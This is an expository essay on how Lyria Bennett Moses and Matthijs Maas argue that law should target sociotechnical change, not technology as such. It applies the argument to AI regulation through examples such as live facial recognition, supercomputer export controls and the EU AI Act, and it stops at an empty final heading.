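# Regulating sociotechnical change rather than technology: the arguments of Lyria Bennett Moses and Matthijs Maas

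## Why Bennett Moses thinks "technology" is the wrong target for law

Law and technology scholarship studies how legislatures, agencies and courts respond when people gain new means of doing things. Most writing in the field takes one invention at a time, lists its dangers and proposes rules for it. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, works on the more general question, and UNSW's profile page *Lyria Bennett Moses* lists the problems of treating "technology" as an object of regulation among her subjects. She wants lawmakers to look at sociotechnical change, meaning the change that a technology in use brings about in what people can do, make or relate to, and in the social effects that follow. Matthijs Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI, has since applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021).

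Bennett Moses set out to answer the complaint that law cannot keep up with technology. Lawyers made it about railways, then about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), computers and the Internet, usually describing a race that law is bound to lose. They still make it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes daily calls to "future proof the law", and estimates that hundreds of statutes against specific technological threats are proposed each year in the United States at the federal level alone. It argues that law must not chase technology at all, however fast technology moves.

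Bennett Moses argues that the law usually has no need to catch up with technology, because all conduct is subject to law, including conduct that a machine assists. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observed that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and that drivers of the latest Holden (an Australian make of car) still have to obey the rules of the road. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, added the example of a Massachusetts court deciding whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature. The court found this easy because earlier judges had accepted typed names at the end of telegrams.

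She still accepts part of the complaint. Many legal problems do appear when technology changes, and they look similar in fields as different as railways and reproductive medicine. This raises the question of what the inventions that cause them have in common.

### Schön's definition and the can opener

"Technology" has no single meaning. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, lists five: tools and techniques, organised systems such as factories, applied science, methods of reaching some goal such as efficiency, and the study of all these. For legal purposes, she uses the definition in Donald Schön's 1967 book *Technology and Change*: "any tool or technique, any product or process", any equipment or method of doing or making, "by which human capability is extended".

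Bennett Moses chose Schön's definition because it shows where technology and law meet. The current state of technology limits which actions people can perform, which objects they can create and which relationships they can form, and law limits which of these are allowed. While something is impossible, nobody has to decide whether to permit it, and rules are drafted without it in mind. Once it becomes possible, someone has to work out how those rules apply to it. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard also use Schön's definition, and they cite Bennett Moses when they exclude legal, social and economic systems from it.

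Taken literally, though, Schön's definition covers many inventions that raise no legal problems. An electric can opener extends human capability slightly, but it only lets people do faster what they already did, so no law needs to change because of it. IVF, by contrast, let infertile couples bear and raise a genetically related child, and it created an industry. It also produced something new, the embryo outside the body, which people could store, test, destroy or fight over in court. Schön's definition therefore marks out the field, but lawyers also need to ask whether an invention makes possible conduct that the existing rules handle badly or not at all.

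### Four types of legal problem

Bennett Moses sorts the resulting trouble into four types, and a single technology may cause all of them, some or none.

One problem is the need for special laws. A new practice may threaten safety or offend values that no existing rule protects, or it may have benefits that people won't get without the law's help. IVF led to both kinds of law. Some governments licensed clinics or limited who could use them, and some required health insurers to pay for treatment.

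Sociotechnical change can also make it unclear how existing rules apply. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed what should happen to their frozen embryos. A court would decide by the embryos' best interests if they were children, but the couple would own them jointly if they were property. No lawyer could have told the couple with confidence how the case would end. The trial judge held that life begins at conception and gave custody to the wife, and the court of appeals ordered joint control. The state's supreme court then decided that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the interests of the two parties.

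Law is full of uncertainty even without new technology, so Bennett Moses has to explain what is special about the uncertainty that new technology creates. She borrows a contrast between two philosophers. H.L.A. Hart wrote about ordinary vagueness, such as whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller skates. A careful drafter can reduce this vagueness by adding a definition. Friedrich Waismann wrote about the possibility that a case will arise that nobody had imagined, which no amount of careful drafting can remove.

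Rules can also turn out to be over-inclusive, covering cases outside their purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases within it. American courts exclude hearsay, but they had long made an exception for business records, provided the record was the original entry or the first permanent copy. This condition made sense for ledgers, but a computer system continually updates its records and discards the earlier versions, so a company can bring only a print-out to court, usually one made for the trial. The exception was meant to admit reliable records, yet it left out reliable computer records, and many courts altered the rule to admit them.

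The last type is obsolescence. A rule can become obsolete because people no longer do the thing it governs, because the facts that justified it have changed, or because it has become too costly to enforce. A California statute of 1872 treated the child of a wife living with her husband as indisputably legitimate, unless the husband was impotent. Impotence was then one of the few ways to know that a husband could not be the father. Blood tests appeared in paternity suits from the 1930s, and the distinction between impotent and fertile husbands began to look arbitrary. California changed the rule in 1980 to let blood tests settle paternity.

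Much of this can happen without new technology, since legislatures write vague and badly aimed rules every year. The difference is who is at fault. The drafter of an unclear rule could have done better, whereas the drafters of 1872 struck a reasonable balance for the world they knew. They can hardly be blamed for failing to foresee later inventions, such as blood tests, that upset it, though their successors can be blamed for responding slowly.

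### Rationale and target

Bennett Moses argued that "technology" is the wrong target for law in a 2013 article, "How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology". Manwaring, who thanks Bennett Moses for comments, reports her reasoning in *Kickstarting Reconnection* (2017), citing the 2013 article point by point. Leenes also reports it in a textbook, *Regulating the new* (2026), but relies mainly on a 2016 handbook chapter in which Bennett Moses returned to the theme.

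Bennett Moses holds that technology is rarely the regulatory rationale for a rule and that it makes a poor regulatory target. These two claims are easy to confuse, but they have different grounds. A rule's rationale is the reason for making it, such as a harm to prevent or a benefit to secure. Its target is whatever its words apply to, which may be an object, a technique, an activity, an actor or an effect.

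On the rationale for regulation, Bennett Moses starts from the same premise as in 2003, that newness does not by itself take anything outside existing law. Manwaring takes this premise from the 2013 article and adds an example. Someone who steals a driverless car in New South Wales commits the same offence as any other car thief. But if the stolen car then crashes, it is far from clear who should pay: the thief, the owner, the manufacturer or the developer of the faulty software that made the theft possible. We therefore learn very little about whether the law needs attention from knowing that a driverless car is involved.

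Her next premise is that governments regulate to prevent harm, reduce risk, correct market failures or protect rights, and that all of these reasons apply even where no technology is involved. As Leenes relays the point, violence, a spreading virus and methane from cattle all call for a response, though none of them is a technology. Some technologies, such as vaccines, reduce harm. If harm justifies rules with or without technology, and technology without harm justifies none, then the reason to regulate is the harm rather than the technology.

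People do sometimes fear a technology as such, but according to Leenes, Bennett Moses argues that public anxiety is mostly about the uncertain effects of something new and untested. That seems right in most cases but less obviously so for human reproductive cloning, where many people object to the technique itself, whatever its effects. Her claim is qualified by "rarely", so it allows for this exception.

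Technology still matters to lawmakers because it changes. When a new practice appears, nobody has yet decided whether to permit, encourage, limit or forbid it, and its newness prompts the decision. Newness also affects when to regulate. The 2013 article discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to control once they are known. Manwaring reports that it can therefore make sense to pass a law before the technology is mature or its risks are fully understood. Lawmakers can thus accept harm as the rationale for regulating without waiting for it to occur.

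Bennett Moses concludes from these premises that "how should we regulate this technology?" is a badly formed question. She would ask how existing law should change, given the things people now make, the activities they perform and the networks they form. She calls this task "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change".

These points about rationale don't yet show that technology is a poor *target* for law. A rule's target can differ from the reason for the rule, and often should. The reason for banning vehicles from a park may be noise, but "no vehicles" is much easier to obey and enforce than "no disturbing noise". A lawmaker could therefore accept everything above and still write rules about drones, embryos or software.

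Part of Bennett Moses's objection is that the word "technology" is far too broad. Most definitions don't require novelty, so they include paper, spoons and aspirin. Yet people who call for the regulation of technology nearly always mean recent technology, as Leenes notes, citing the 2013 article. What counts as "new technology" also keeps changing. Leenes recalls that around 2010 the standard list of emerging technologies included nanotechnology and robotics but not artificial intelligence. Bennett Moses had already compared studying law through its technological cases to preparing for a country practice by studying "the law of the horse", reading every case with a horse in it and never learning contract or tort.

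The rest of her argument concerns rules that name a particular technology, and the evidence comes from her earlier articles. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. At the time that meant digital tape, so the Act put royalties on digital audio recording devices and media. Then people began copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. The reason for compensating copyright owners still held, but the devices subject to royalties had become nearly irrelevant. Bennett Moses saw the same weakness in an Australian statute, Victoria's Infertility Treatment Act 1995, which defined the procedures it governed as transfers into "the body of a woman". She noted that none of the Act's safeguards would apply if doctors incubated an embryo in an artificial womb. Judges can extend a common law rule to fit its purpose,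 but they can extend a statute only as far as its words allow.

These cases show that a technological term can come loose from the purpose of a rule. They do not show that it always will, and Bennett Moses does not say so. Among her own examples is the American railway safety statute of 1893. Power brakes and automatic couplers could have saved many railway workers, yet of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 only 16,287 had train brakes. Congress made such equipment compulsory, and took away an important defence against injury claims from employers who did without it. The rationale was the death rate and the target was hardware, and she presents the Act as a sensible remedy. She also thinks it arguable that the law should restrict unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited emails, since the costs differ. (Nor does she believe that vaguer wording is the cure, which is her quarrel with technology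 neutrality, the principle that law should address uses and effects without naming or favouring a particular technology.)

The claim about targets is therefore the weaker of the two. It depends on how fast the technology is changing and how closely the chosen term matches the law's purpose, and a lawmaker has to judge both case by case.

### From technological to sociotechnical change

Bennett Moses set a narrower scope in her early work. The 2003 article mentions that time-saving technologies contributed to the liberation of women, but it excludes the law's response to social change, whether or not technology caused the change. In 2007, in *Recurring Dilemmas*, she considered only technologies that prompt legal change "by their very existence". She excluded cases where the law responds to a chain of social effects, as might happen if slightly cheaper widgets together transformed an economy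 and led to tax or industrial reform.

In a 2006 blog post, *Distinguishing law and behavioral change*, and at more length in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses argued that social change is usually slower and easier to foresee than technological change. Disputes about a technology can also reach the courts before the technology is in general use. The first American case about harm to an embryo in vitro, for example, arose from events in 1973, about five years before the first IVF birth. Reformers also argue differently about the two kinds of change. Campaigners against racial discrimination said that the laws had always been unjust, whereas nobody thinks railway regulation was needed before railways existed.

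Bennett Moses's concept of sociotechnical change had broadened by 2013. According to Manwaring, who takes the concept from that year's article, sociotechnical change happens when someone invents or modifies a product, and also when the conduct it enables becomes part of social practice. Similarly, the 2016 chapter, as quoted by Leenes, refers to activities that are "possible and performed", whereas the 2007 articles had focused on what was possible. The difference matters most for old technologies that spread. Internet connections were not new when manufacturers began putting them into fridges and cars, so a test based on invention would miss most of the change. A test that also counts practice would cover the billions of connected objects and the legal questions they raise.

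The four types of problem still apply under the wider concept, and Manwaring uses them unchanged for connected objects. But the wider concept weakens the case for treating technological change separately from social change, since practices spread gradually and lawmakers can watch them spread. In exchange, Bennett Moses can better describe why rules fail. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, similarly argues that policymakers write rules with a typical setting in mind, and that it is "really, the social use of technology" that changes the setting and upsets the balance they struck.

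"Sociotechnical" also has an older and broader use. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), an explainer from an American research institute, traces the term "sociotechnical systems" to a group of British sociologists. On this view, any adequate explanation of why a system works or fails must include social factors. That is a claim about what technologies are at all times, whereas sociotechnical change is a difference between one time and another. A railway that has run the same service for forty years is still a sociotechnical system, with its staff, passengers, timetables and habits, but it may give a legislature no reason to change any rules. By contrast, when railways first spread across the United States, each company kept its own time (Leenes notes that Pittsburgh at one point had six different times), and people who had set their clocks by the sun now needed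 a common one.

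## How Maas applies the idea to AI

Maas asks how to regulate "a changing technology, with changing uses, in a changing world". He released *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* as a preprint in June 2021, and it is now chapter 18 of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues (Indian edition, 2025). He keeps Bennett Moses's distinction between the rationale for a rule and its target, and uses it to sort through the many existing proposals for AI regulation.

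### Two silos

Maas divides existing work on AI governance into two kinds. Technology-centric work takes AI applications one at a time, so one group of experts writes about driverless cars, another about drones and another about medical software. Law-centric work starts from an established legal field or doctrine and examines how AI affects it. For example, a copyright lawyer asks who owns a picture made by a machine, and a tort lawyer asks who pays when a machine injures someone.

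Maas thinks both kinds of work are important but often siloed. Suppose pilots, doctors and soldiers all come to trust automated advice and stop checking it. Experts on each machine may treat this problem as specific to their own subject and propose three unrelated remedies. Rayón-Viña (2026) writes in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that people who focus on an algorithm's novelty also tend to underestimate how far it continues familiar problems, such as market power and inequality. Maas wants to complement the two approaches with one that looks for patterns of change across applications and fields of law.

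Maas draws on "TechLaw", a young field whose scholars compare the legal problems that different technologies cause. Crootof and Ard criticise what they call exceptionalism, in which a scholar finds a technology exceptional and concludes that it needs new law, or finds it unexceptional and concludes that existing law is enough. Scholars then have to start again with each new technology. Crootof and Ard want lawyers to begin by identifying the kind of uncertainty they face. It may be unclear whether or how existing law applies, or the law may apply but fail to achieve its aims. It may also be unclear which court, agency or legislature has the authority and competence to decide. Bennett Moses's four types of legal problem largely overlap with these uncertainties, but none concerns who should decide.

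Crootof and Ard also want lawmakers to choose deliberately between a permissive and a precautionary approach, because the choice determines who has to campaign to change the law. The people a technology harms must organise to get a rule under a permissive approach, while those who stand to profit must organise to remove one under a precautionary approach. A few firms with a lot at stake usually organise more easily than a large public in which each person loses a little, which suggests that mistakenly permissive approaches will often last longer than mistakenly precautionary ones.

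Crootof and Ard disagree with Maas about whether some technologies deserve special status. In a 2020 article, Hin-Yan Liu, Maas and four co-authors reserved the term "legally disruptive" for developments that can displace core legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or distort how a legal system works. Crootof and Ard see no need for such a threshold, since any technology, as its uses change, can produce any of the uncertainties they describe. In the 2021 chapter, Maas still wants a filter, but one that concerns society more than legal doctrine. He asks when and why AI applications "actually do create a meaningful rationale for new regulation". Some such filter seems unavoidable, because regulators can't examine every new use of AI.

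### The rationale and the AI stack

To decide whether an AI application gives a reason for new rules, the regulator therefore looks first for a sociotechnical change, and then for a harm, a risk or a benefit that existing law handles badly as a result. A technical advance alone is not enough, as with Bennett Moses's can opener. If a spam filter catches 99 per cent of junk mail instead of 98, people go on using email as before.

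To trace how an advance in computing leads to such a change, Maas divides AI into four levels, which he calls a stack. Rayón-Viña gives the version in his later book:

- Techniques are the algorithms and methods that make machine decisions faster or more accurate.
- Capabilities are the functions that these techniques produce, which can complement or replace human performance.
- Applications are uses of the capabilities in particular domains and industries.
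- Sociotechnical impacts are the changes in behaviour, social relations and power structures that follow from the applications.

The levels don't match one to one, because a single technique can produce many capabilities, and one capability can have applications with opposite effects. Software that imitates a voice can let a patient who has lost their speech talk again or let a fraudster pose as somebody's daughter on the phone. A regulator who learns only that voice imitation has improved therefore knows very little about what to do.

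In Bennett Moses's terms, the rationale for a rule comes from the impacts, the highest of the four levels. The rule's target could be at any of these levels, so Maas needs a further step to choose among them.

### Six kinds of problem

Maas takes that step by asking what kind of problem the application raises. He names six recurring types, which he calls problem logics. As Rayón-Viña explains it, a regulator identifies the main logic in a case and then picks legal or institutional tools that suit it. The names below are Maas's, but the explanations, examples and suggested responses are illustrations.

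*Ethical challenges* arise when an application conflicts with people's rights or values, even if it works as its makers intended. For example, an employer might use software to guess which applicants are likely to become pregnant. Better engineering won't help, because the objection is to the software's purpose. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and the law can then forbid the practice or allow it on conditions such as consent or a right of appeal.

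*Security threats* come from people who use AI to attack others or who attack an AI system. The response is to keep dangerous tools from likely attackers, punish those who misuse them and make potential victims harder to hurt.

*Safety risks* come from systems that fail or behave in ways nobody wanted. The usual remedies are testing, technical standards, human supervision and liability for damage. Safety rules address developers who mostly want their product to work, whereas security rules have to work against opponents who will look for a way round them.

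*Structural shifts* are changes in the circumstances in which people, companies or states make decisions. For example, two rival states might each automate their military warning systems for fear that the other will react faster, leaving both with less time to find out that an alarm is false. This can happen without a malfunction or anyone to blame, so product testing and punishment are of little use. The two states need an agreement, or at least a way to reassure each other.

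*Common benefits* are gains that people are unlikely to get without collective effort. For example, a tool that diagnoses crop disease in a language few rich people speak may be very valuable but attract no investors. Governments can respond by funding it, sharing data or widening access. With this category, Maas allows for a reason to regulate other than preventing harm.

*Governance disruption* occurs when AI changes the law itself or the work of governing. Rayón-Viña describes three forms. AI can expose gaps that force the law to develop, replace established legal practices with automated ones, or help erode a body of rules altogether. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives two examples of gaps: maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Legislatures can close such gaps with a simple amendment.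 Automated legal decisions raise a harder problem, because someone must settle which decisions officials may hand over to machines and how citizens can challenge the results.

The regulator must also decide whom to regulate. Upstream rules apply to the developers of AI models, and downstream rules to those who deploy or use them. There are few developers, and a developer can correct a fault once for everybody, but may not know what customers will do with the product. A hospital or a police force knows how it is using a system, but usually can't alter how the system works. Chesterman reports that Maas looks to earlier technologies for the advantages and drawbacks of upstream and downstream rules.

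### An illustration: live facial recognition by police

Live facial recognition, which is not Maas's own example, illustrates how the steps fit together. IDOS (2025), a German research institute, describes facial recognition as checking who someone is by comparing the face in a picture or video with faces already on file. In the live version, police cameras compare people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past.

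Police have always searched crowds for wanted people, and an officer doing this with a sheet of photographs needs no new statute. With live facial recognition, the same officer can check everyone on the street without stopping anybody, at almost no cost per face. Rules written for an officer who stops one person for a particular reason may not protect thousands of people who are checked without noticing. If the practice becomes routine, some people may also stay away from demonstrations or change their behaviour in other ways. These possibilities are reasons to review the law. Other wrongs need no new law, such as an officer inventing a match to justify an arrest, as dishonest officers have long done with invented witnesses.

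The rationale for regulation also depends on how widely police use the cameras. Long before facial recognition came into wide use in the 2020s, engineers had shown that it could work, so the date of its invention would have been a poor guide to when the law needed attention.

In the stack, the technique might be a neural network trained on photographs of faces. The capability is matching a face in a video to a face on a list. The application is a police force scanning a shopping street, and the impact is that people can no longer assume they are anonymous in a crowd. Much the same technique can unlock a phone, but the impact is slight because the owner has agreed to it and theirs is the only face on the list.

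All six problem logics apply to the police cameras. Checking people whom nobody suspects is an ethical challenge, as is a system that makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. A false match that leads to the arrest of an innocent person is a safety risk. A thief who steals the database is a security threat, and so is an officer who uses it to follow a former partner. A lasting change in the balance of power between the police and protesters would be a structural shift. Finding missing children faster would be a common benefit. The cameras would cause governance disruption if a computer match came to replace an officer's own grounds for suspicion.

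The regulator has to decide which of these matters most, because the remedies conflict. More accurate software would reduce false arrests, but it wouldn't help people who object to surveillance, and it might make the structural problem worse, because police with error-free cameras could follow anyone. Maas's categories can help the regulator see this conflict, but they don't settle it. Regulators in a city that has just had a terrorist attack and in one where people remember a secret police could both apply his six categories correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

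Suppose the regulator decides that mass surveillance is the main problem, followed by false arrest. A ban on the technique would also cover its use in telephones and photo albums. A rule against "making people feel watched" would target the impact directly, but no police officer could tell in advance whether a given camera broke it. The best target is probably the application, which is police identifying people in public places. Downstream rules would limit where the cameras may operate and who may be on the watchlist. To address false matches, it makes sense to add an upstream rule requiring the manufacturer to test the software on different groups of people before selling it.

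Maas ends the chapter with four ways regulators can use the approach. *Triage* means deciding what deserves attention first, and police cameras would come well ahead of telephone locks. *Tailoring* means fitting the rule to the problem, as with watchlist limits for surveillance and accuracy tests for false arrests. *Timing and responsiveness* concern when to act and how to adjust afterwards. Given the Collingridge dilemma, it makes sense to set limits before a police force builds its routines around the cameras, but with a date for review. *Design* concerns the form of the rule and the institutions behind it. A rule on "identifying people at a distance" instead of "facial recognition" will also cover a system that recognises people by their walk.

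### The dissertation and the book

These ideas belong to a longer project on international law. Maas's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted to the University of Copenhagen in September 2020, already contained an overview of the six problem logics. He was concerned that AI would keep changing after states had agreed on rules for it. New capabilities and uses would put constant pressure on earlier treaties and institutions, and it would often be unclear when or why states needed new ones.

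Maas expanded the dissertation into a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which Oxford University Press published with open access. Sociotechnical change is the first of the book's three lenses, and Maas describes AI in that chapter's title as a "regulatory rationale and target". The second lens is governance disruption, which is also one of the six problems. AI may change how states make, monitor and enforce international law, so the tools for governing AI may change while they are in use.

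The third lens is regime complexity, which Chesterman defines as the interaction of many global governance mechanisms with overlapping mandates. Bodies that deal with trade, human rights, aviation and arms control already have some claim to govern AI, and Maas expects that any new institution will have to fit in among them. A regulator with a good rationale and a suitable target may therefore still have to ask who else is regulating the same thing. This question is close to what Crootof and Ard call institutional uncertainty.

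Maas's book is about global governance, but he thinks that much of it also applies to domestic law, including its guidance on when, where and how to regulate AI. He says this in a mock interview with himself, *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, where he also names "technology" as the most misused word in technology law.

### Techniques or capabilities?

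Maas proposes to focus on capabilities when regulating advanced AI, his term for systems with a wide potential for misuse, mistakes and systemic risk. This is a little surprising, since capabilities are fairly low in the stack. Chesterman reports that Maas is sceptical of attempts to ban AI techniques, because the techniques either have both harmful and beneficial uses or don't correspond neatly to an identifiable harm. Bans that draw a red line have a better historical record, but their drafters must specify the harm they want to avoid. Some seem to be gaining support, such as a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

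This moves the target of regulation back towards the technology. Bennett Moses asks what people can newly do, whereas a capability in Maas's stack is something a system can do. The two often go together, but a model that can design a toxin has that capability even if it is locked in a laboratory and has affected nobody. A rule about capabilities could therefore apply to it before any sociotechnical change occurs, on the grounds that regulators expect such a change and want to prevent it.

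A capability is still a better target than a technique by Bennett Moses's own reasoning. Had the Audio Home Recording Act covered any equipment able to make digital copies of music, it would still have applied when copying moved to computers. But it would also have put a royalty on every personal computer, including those whose owners never copied a song. A rule that targets capabilities rather than techniques is less likely to miss new ways of doing the same thing, but more likely to cover harmless uses.

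*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* summarises a related complaint from critics of rules on AI models, that constraining models can hold back productive applications while doing little to prevent harm. The complaint is strong where the harm depends on the setting, as with facial recognition, and there the application is the better target for rules. It is much weaker where a single misuse could be disastrous and a rule about use would come too late. A model's skill at breaking into computer systems may be such a case. In mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were changing attitudes to red lines.

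Capabilities are also hard to measure, so lawmakers may be tempted to use a substitute such as computing power, which brings them back to regulating hardware. Maas gives a cautionary example in a footnote to his book, and he mentions the footnote in the mock interview. The United States revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade, from 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001.

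## Technology neutrality and the EU AI Act as tests of the argument

Technology neutrality has been a leading principle of EU regulation since the late 1990s. It took hold in telecommunications, where it meant that regulators should treat competing networks alike and let the market choose between them. Its supporters, like those of the sociotechnical approach, want lawmakers to focus on what people do with a device rather than on the device itself, so the two are easy to confuse. But technology neutrality is mostly advice about which words to avoid once a legislator has decided to make a rule. Bennett Moses and Maas are more concerned with the earlier question of whether anything has changed that calls for a rule, and why.

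Whether a rule is technology-neutral is a separate question from whether there is good reason to pass it. The American railway statute of 1893 required particular hardware, so it was not technology-neutral, but Congress had a very good reason for passing it. If a legislature responded to a slightly better can opener by licensing "all devices for opening sealed containers", the law would be technology-neutral but unnecessary.

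### Why neutral drafting is not enough

By 2007 more than four hundred articles referred to technology-neutral laws, but Bennett Moses found that few discussed how to write them. In *Recurring Dilemmas* she separates the hope that such laws will treat competing technologies fairly from the hope that they will keep working as technology changes. She thinks good drafting can secure fairness between existing technologies, but often can't secure either goal for technologies not yet invented.

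Bennett Moses gives the example of a law requiring anti-lock brakes in every new vehicle. The law favours one product, so the drafter replaces it with a performance standard that requires a car to stop within a set distance from a given speed, on a road under a given depth of water. Any braking system can now compete. Then a manufacturer builds a car that brakes poorly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It may save just as many lives, but nobody can legally sell it. The drafter could instead forbid harmful collisions with stationary objects, but that rule would make little sense for a flying car. To be sure of treating every future invention fairly, the drafter would have to write something as general as the ultimate goal, such as "All must act so as to preserve human life". No car maker would design a safer car because of that rule, and nobody could tell from it how to weigh safety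 against cost.

Some goals work at this level of generality, such as Bennett Moses's example of limits on market power, but most don't. The drafter of a neutral law also has to avoid words that will become unclear, yet a legislator in 1800 could hardly have foreseen that "mother" would become ambiguous once one woman could carry another's genetic child. Drafters also can't always foresee which goals will become obsolete. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, stations could avoid interference only by transmitting on separate frequencies. Engineers later found ways for several transmitters to share one frequency, which weakened the case for granting exclusive rights to frequencies. Bennett Moses argues that Congress could not have written a law in 1927 that was both neutral and effective. She offers the modest advice that drafters state a rule in terms of the most general goal at which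 it still works, and define words, such as "document", that are shorthand for something wider.

Bennett Moses concludes that neutrality should be a property of the whole legal system rather than of each statute. A legislature can set the goal of safe vehicles and leave the stopping distances to an agency, whose experts can revise them faster than legislators can amend an Act. Courts can interpret rules according to their purpose. She rejects the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal to let judges repeal outdated statutes, because obsolescence is only a small part of the problem. For the United States, she also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so American agencies can no longer settle uncertainty in the way she described.

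Agencies and courts mostly work with existing rules, so Bennett Moses gives law reform bodies the job of noticing when a rule is missing. They would first list the things, activities and relationships that a new technology makes possible, and ask whether any of them should be restricted. They would then go through the existing rules, asking whether each one applies, whether its purpose suggests that it should, and whether its justification depended on the new thing not existing. She admits that doing this rigorously could take a professional lifetime. But the procedure starts from what people can newly do, so her critique of technology-neutral drafting leads back to a focus on sociotechnical change. The procedure also helps expose lawmakers who use a new technology as an excuse to change a rule they never liked.

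### Defining AI, and the supercomputer that became a desktop

A lawmaker who decides on special rules for AI must define it. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas argues that no definition is best for everyone, because people define AI for three purposes: building it, studying it and regulating it. Builders need to agree on which techniques belong to the field and what the field is trying to make. Researchers studying AI need terms for tracing how data, chips and labour turn into applications and then into social effects. Regulators need a term that settles who has duties.

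A term that is useful in research can work badly in regulation. "Artificial general intelligence" may be a fine research goal, but a system could do serious damage before anyone agrees that it is general. Maas thinks regulators usually do better with definitions based on impacts or capabilities, which fits his preference for capabilities as a target. He also cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's requirements that a legal definition be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and that it be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Maas warns that these requirements can conflict.

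Lawmakers use a statute's terms as a proxy for its purpose, and Maas uses "governance misspecification" for cases where those terms fail to serve that purpose. This can happen because lawmakers misunderstand the technology from the start or because the technology later changes. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s prohibited states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

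His other main example, which he also cites in his book, is the American export threshold for supercomputers. The United States wanted to keep rival states from using powerful computers for military work such as simulating nuclear tests, so it required exporters to get a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, dates this original threshold to 1992, though Maas attributes it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement that dates only from 1996. The government raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 the limit for countries such as Russia and China was 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for any buyer, and in August 2000 it became 28,000 for all buyers there. By January 2002, according to *Export Controls* (GAO 2002), a report by Congress's audit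 agency, the government was raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 limit.

An earlier report with the same main title, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Buyers could link many smaller computers that needed no licence, and engineers had already built such clusters with about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. No new limit could have fixed this, because the law was meant to control computing power, which no longer depended on the speed of a single computer. A lower limit would have caught ordinary office equipment, and a higher one would have let buyers build still faster clusters.

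The government also tried to regulate use, by distinguishing between military and civilian buyers. This distinction was much closer to the purpose of the law than any count of operations, but officials had to find out what buyers did with the machines after delivery. As McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the distinction in 2000. In early 2002 it still had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

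### What the AI Act regulates by use

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, without naming any technique, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission wanted the definition to be as neutral and future-proof as possible, while member state governments and much of the industry pressed for a narrower one based on machine learning because they wanted legal certainty.

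This wide definition brings hardly any duties on its own, though it would be badly over-inclusive if it brought heavy ones. The duties depend mainly on how a system is used. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring. It classes as high-risk the AI systems used for certain purposes in listed areas, including education, law enforcement and migration, and those that serve as safety components in products such as machinery. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. Providers of chatbots mainly have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and most other systems carry no special duties. A university that uses a language program to proofread its posters has almost no duties under the Act, but the high-risk duties apply if it uses similar software to grade exams.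 Tying duties to the activity in this way is roughly what Bennett Moses would recommend.

At its outer edge, though, the Act still depends on a technology. The recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Suppose one welfare office ranks applicants with a trained model and another with a fixed formula that an official typed in years ago. The formula could be just as unfair, but only the model counts as AI. The reason for protecting applicants covers both offices and the target covers one. (Whether AI should have its own law at all is a wider argument.)

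Lists of uses can also become outdated, because the Commission can add new high-risk uses only within the areas already listed. A harmful use in another area would have to wait for new legislation. Rules about uses can also be over-inclusive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" because the old wording could have classified systems as high-risk when their dangers did not justify it. Systems used solely for convenience or to optimise performance no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

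The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Bennett Moses's argument about institutions suggests that such problems are likely. A manufacturer learns very little from a neutral requirement that a system be accurate until somebody has worked out how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. In the EU, private standards organisations in which industry has a strong influence do most of that work. Some of their choices, such as how much bias to tolerate, are political, and voters have little say in them.

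### General-purpose models and upstream rules

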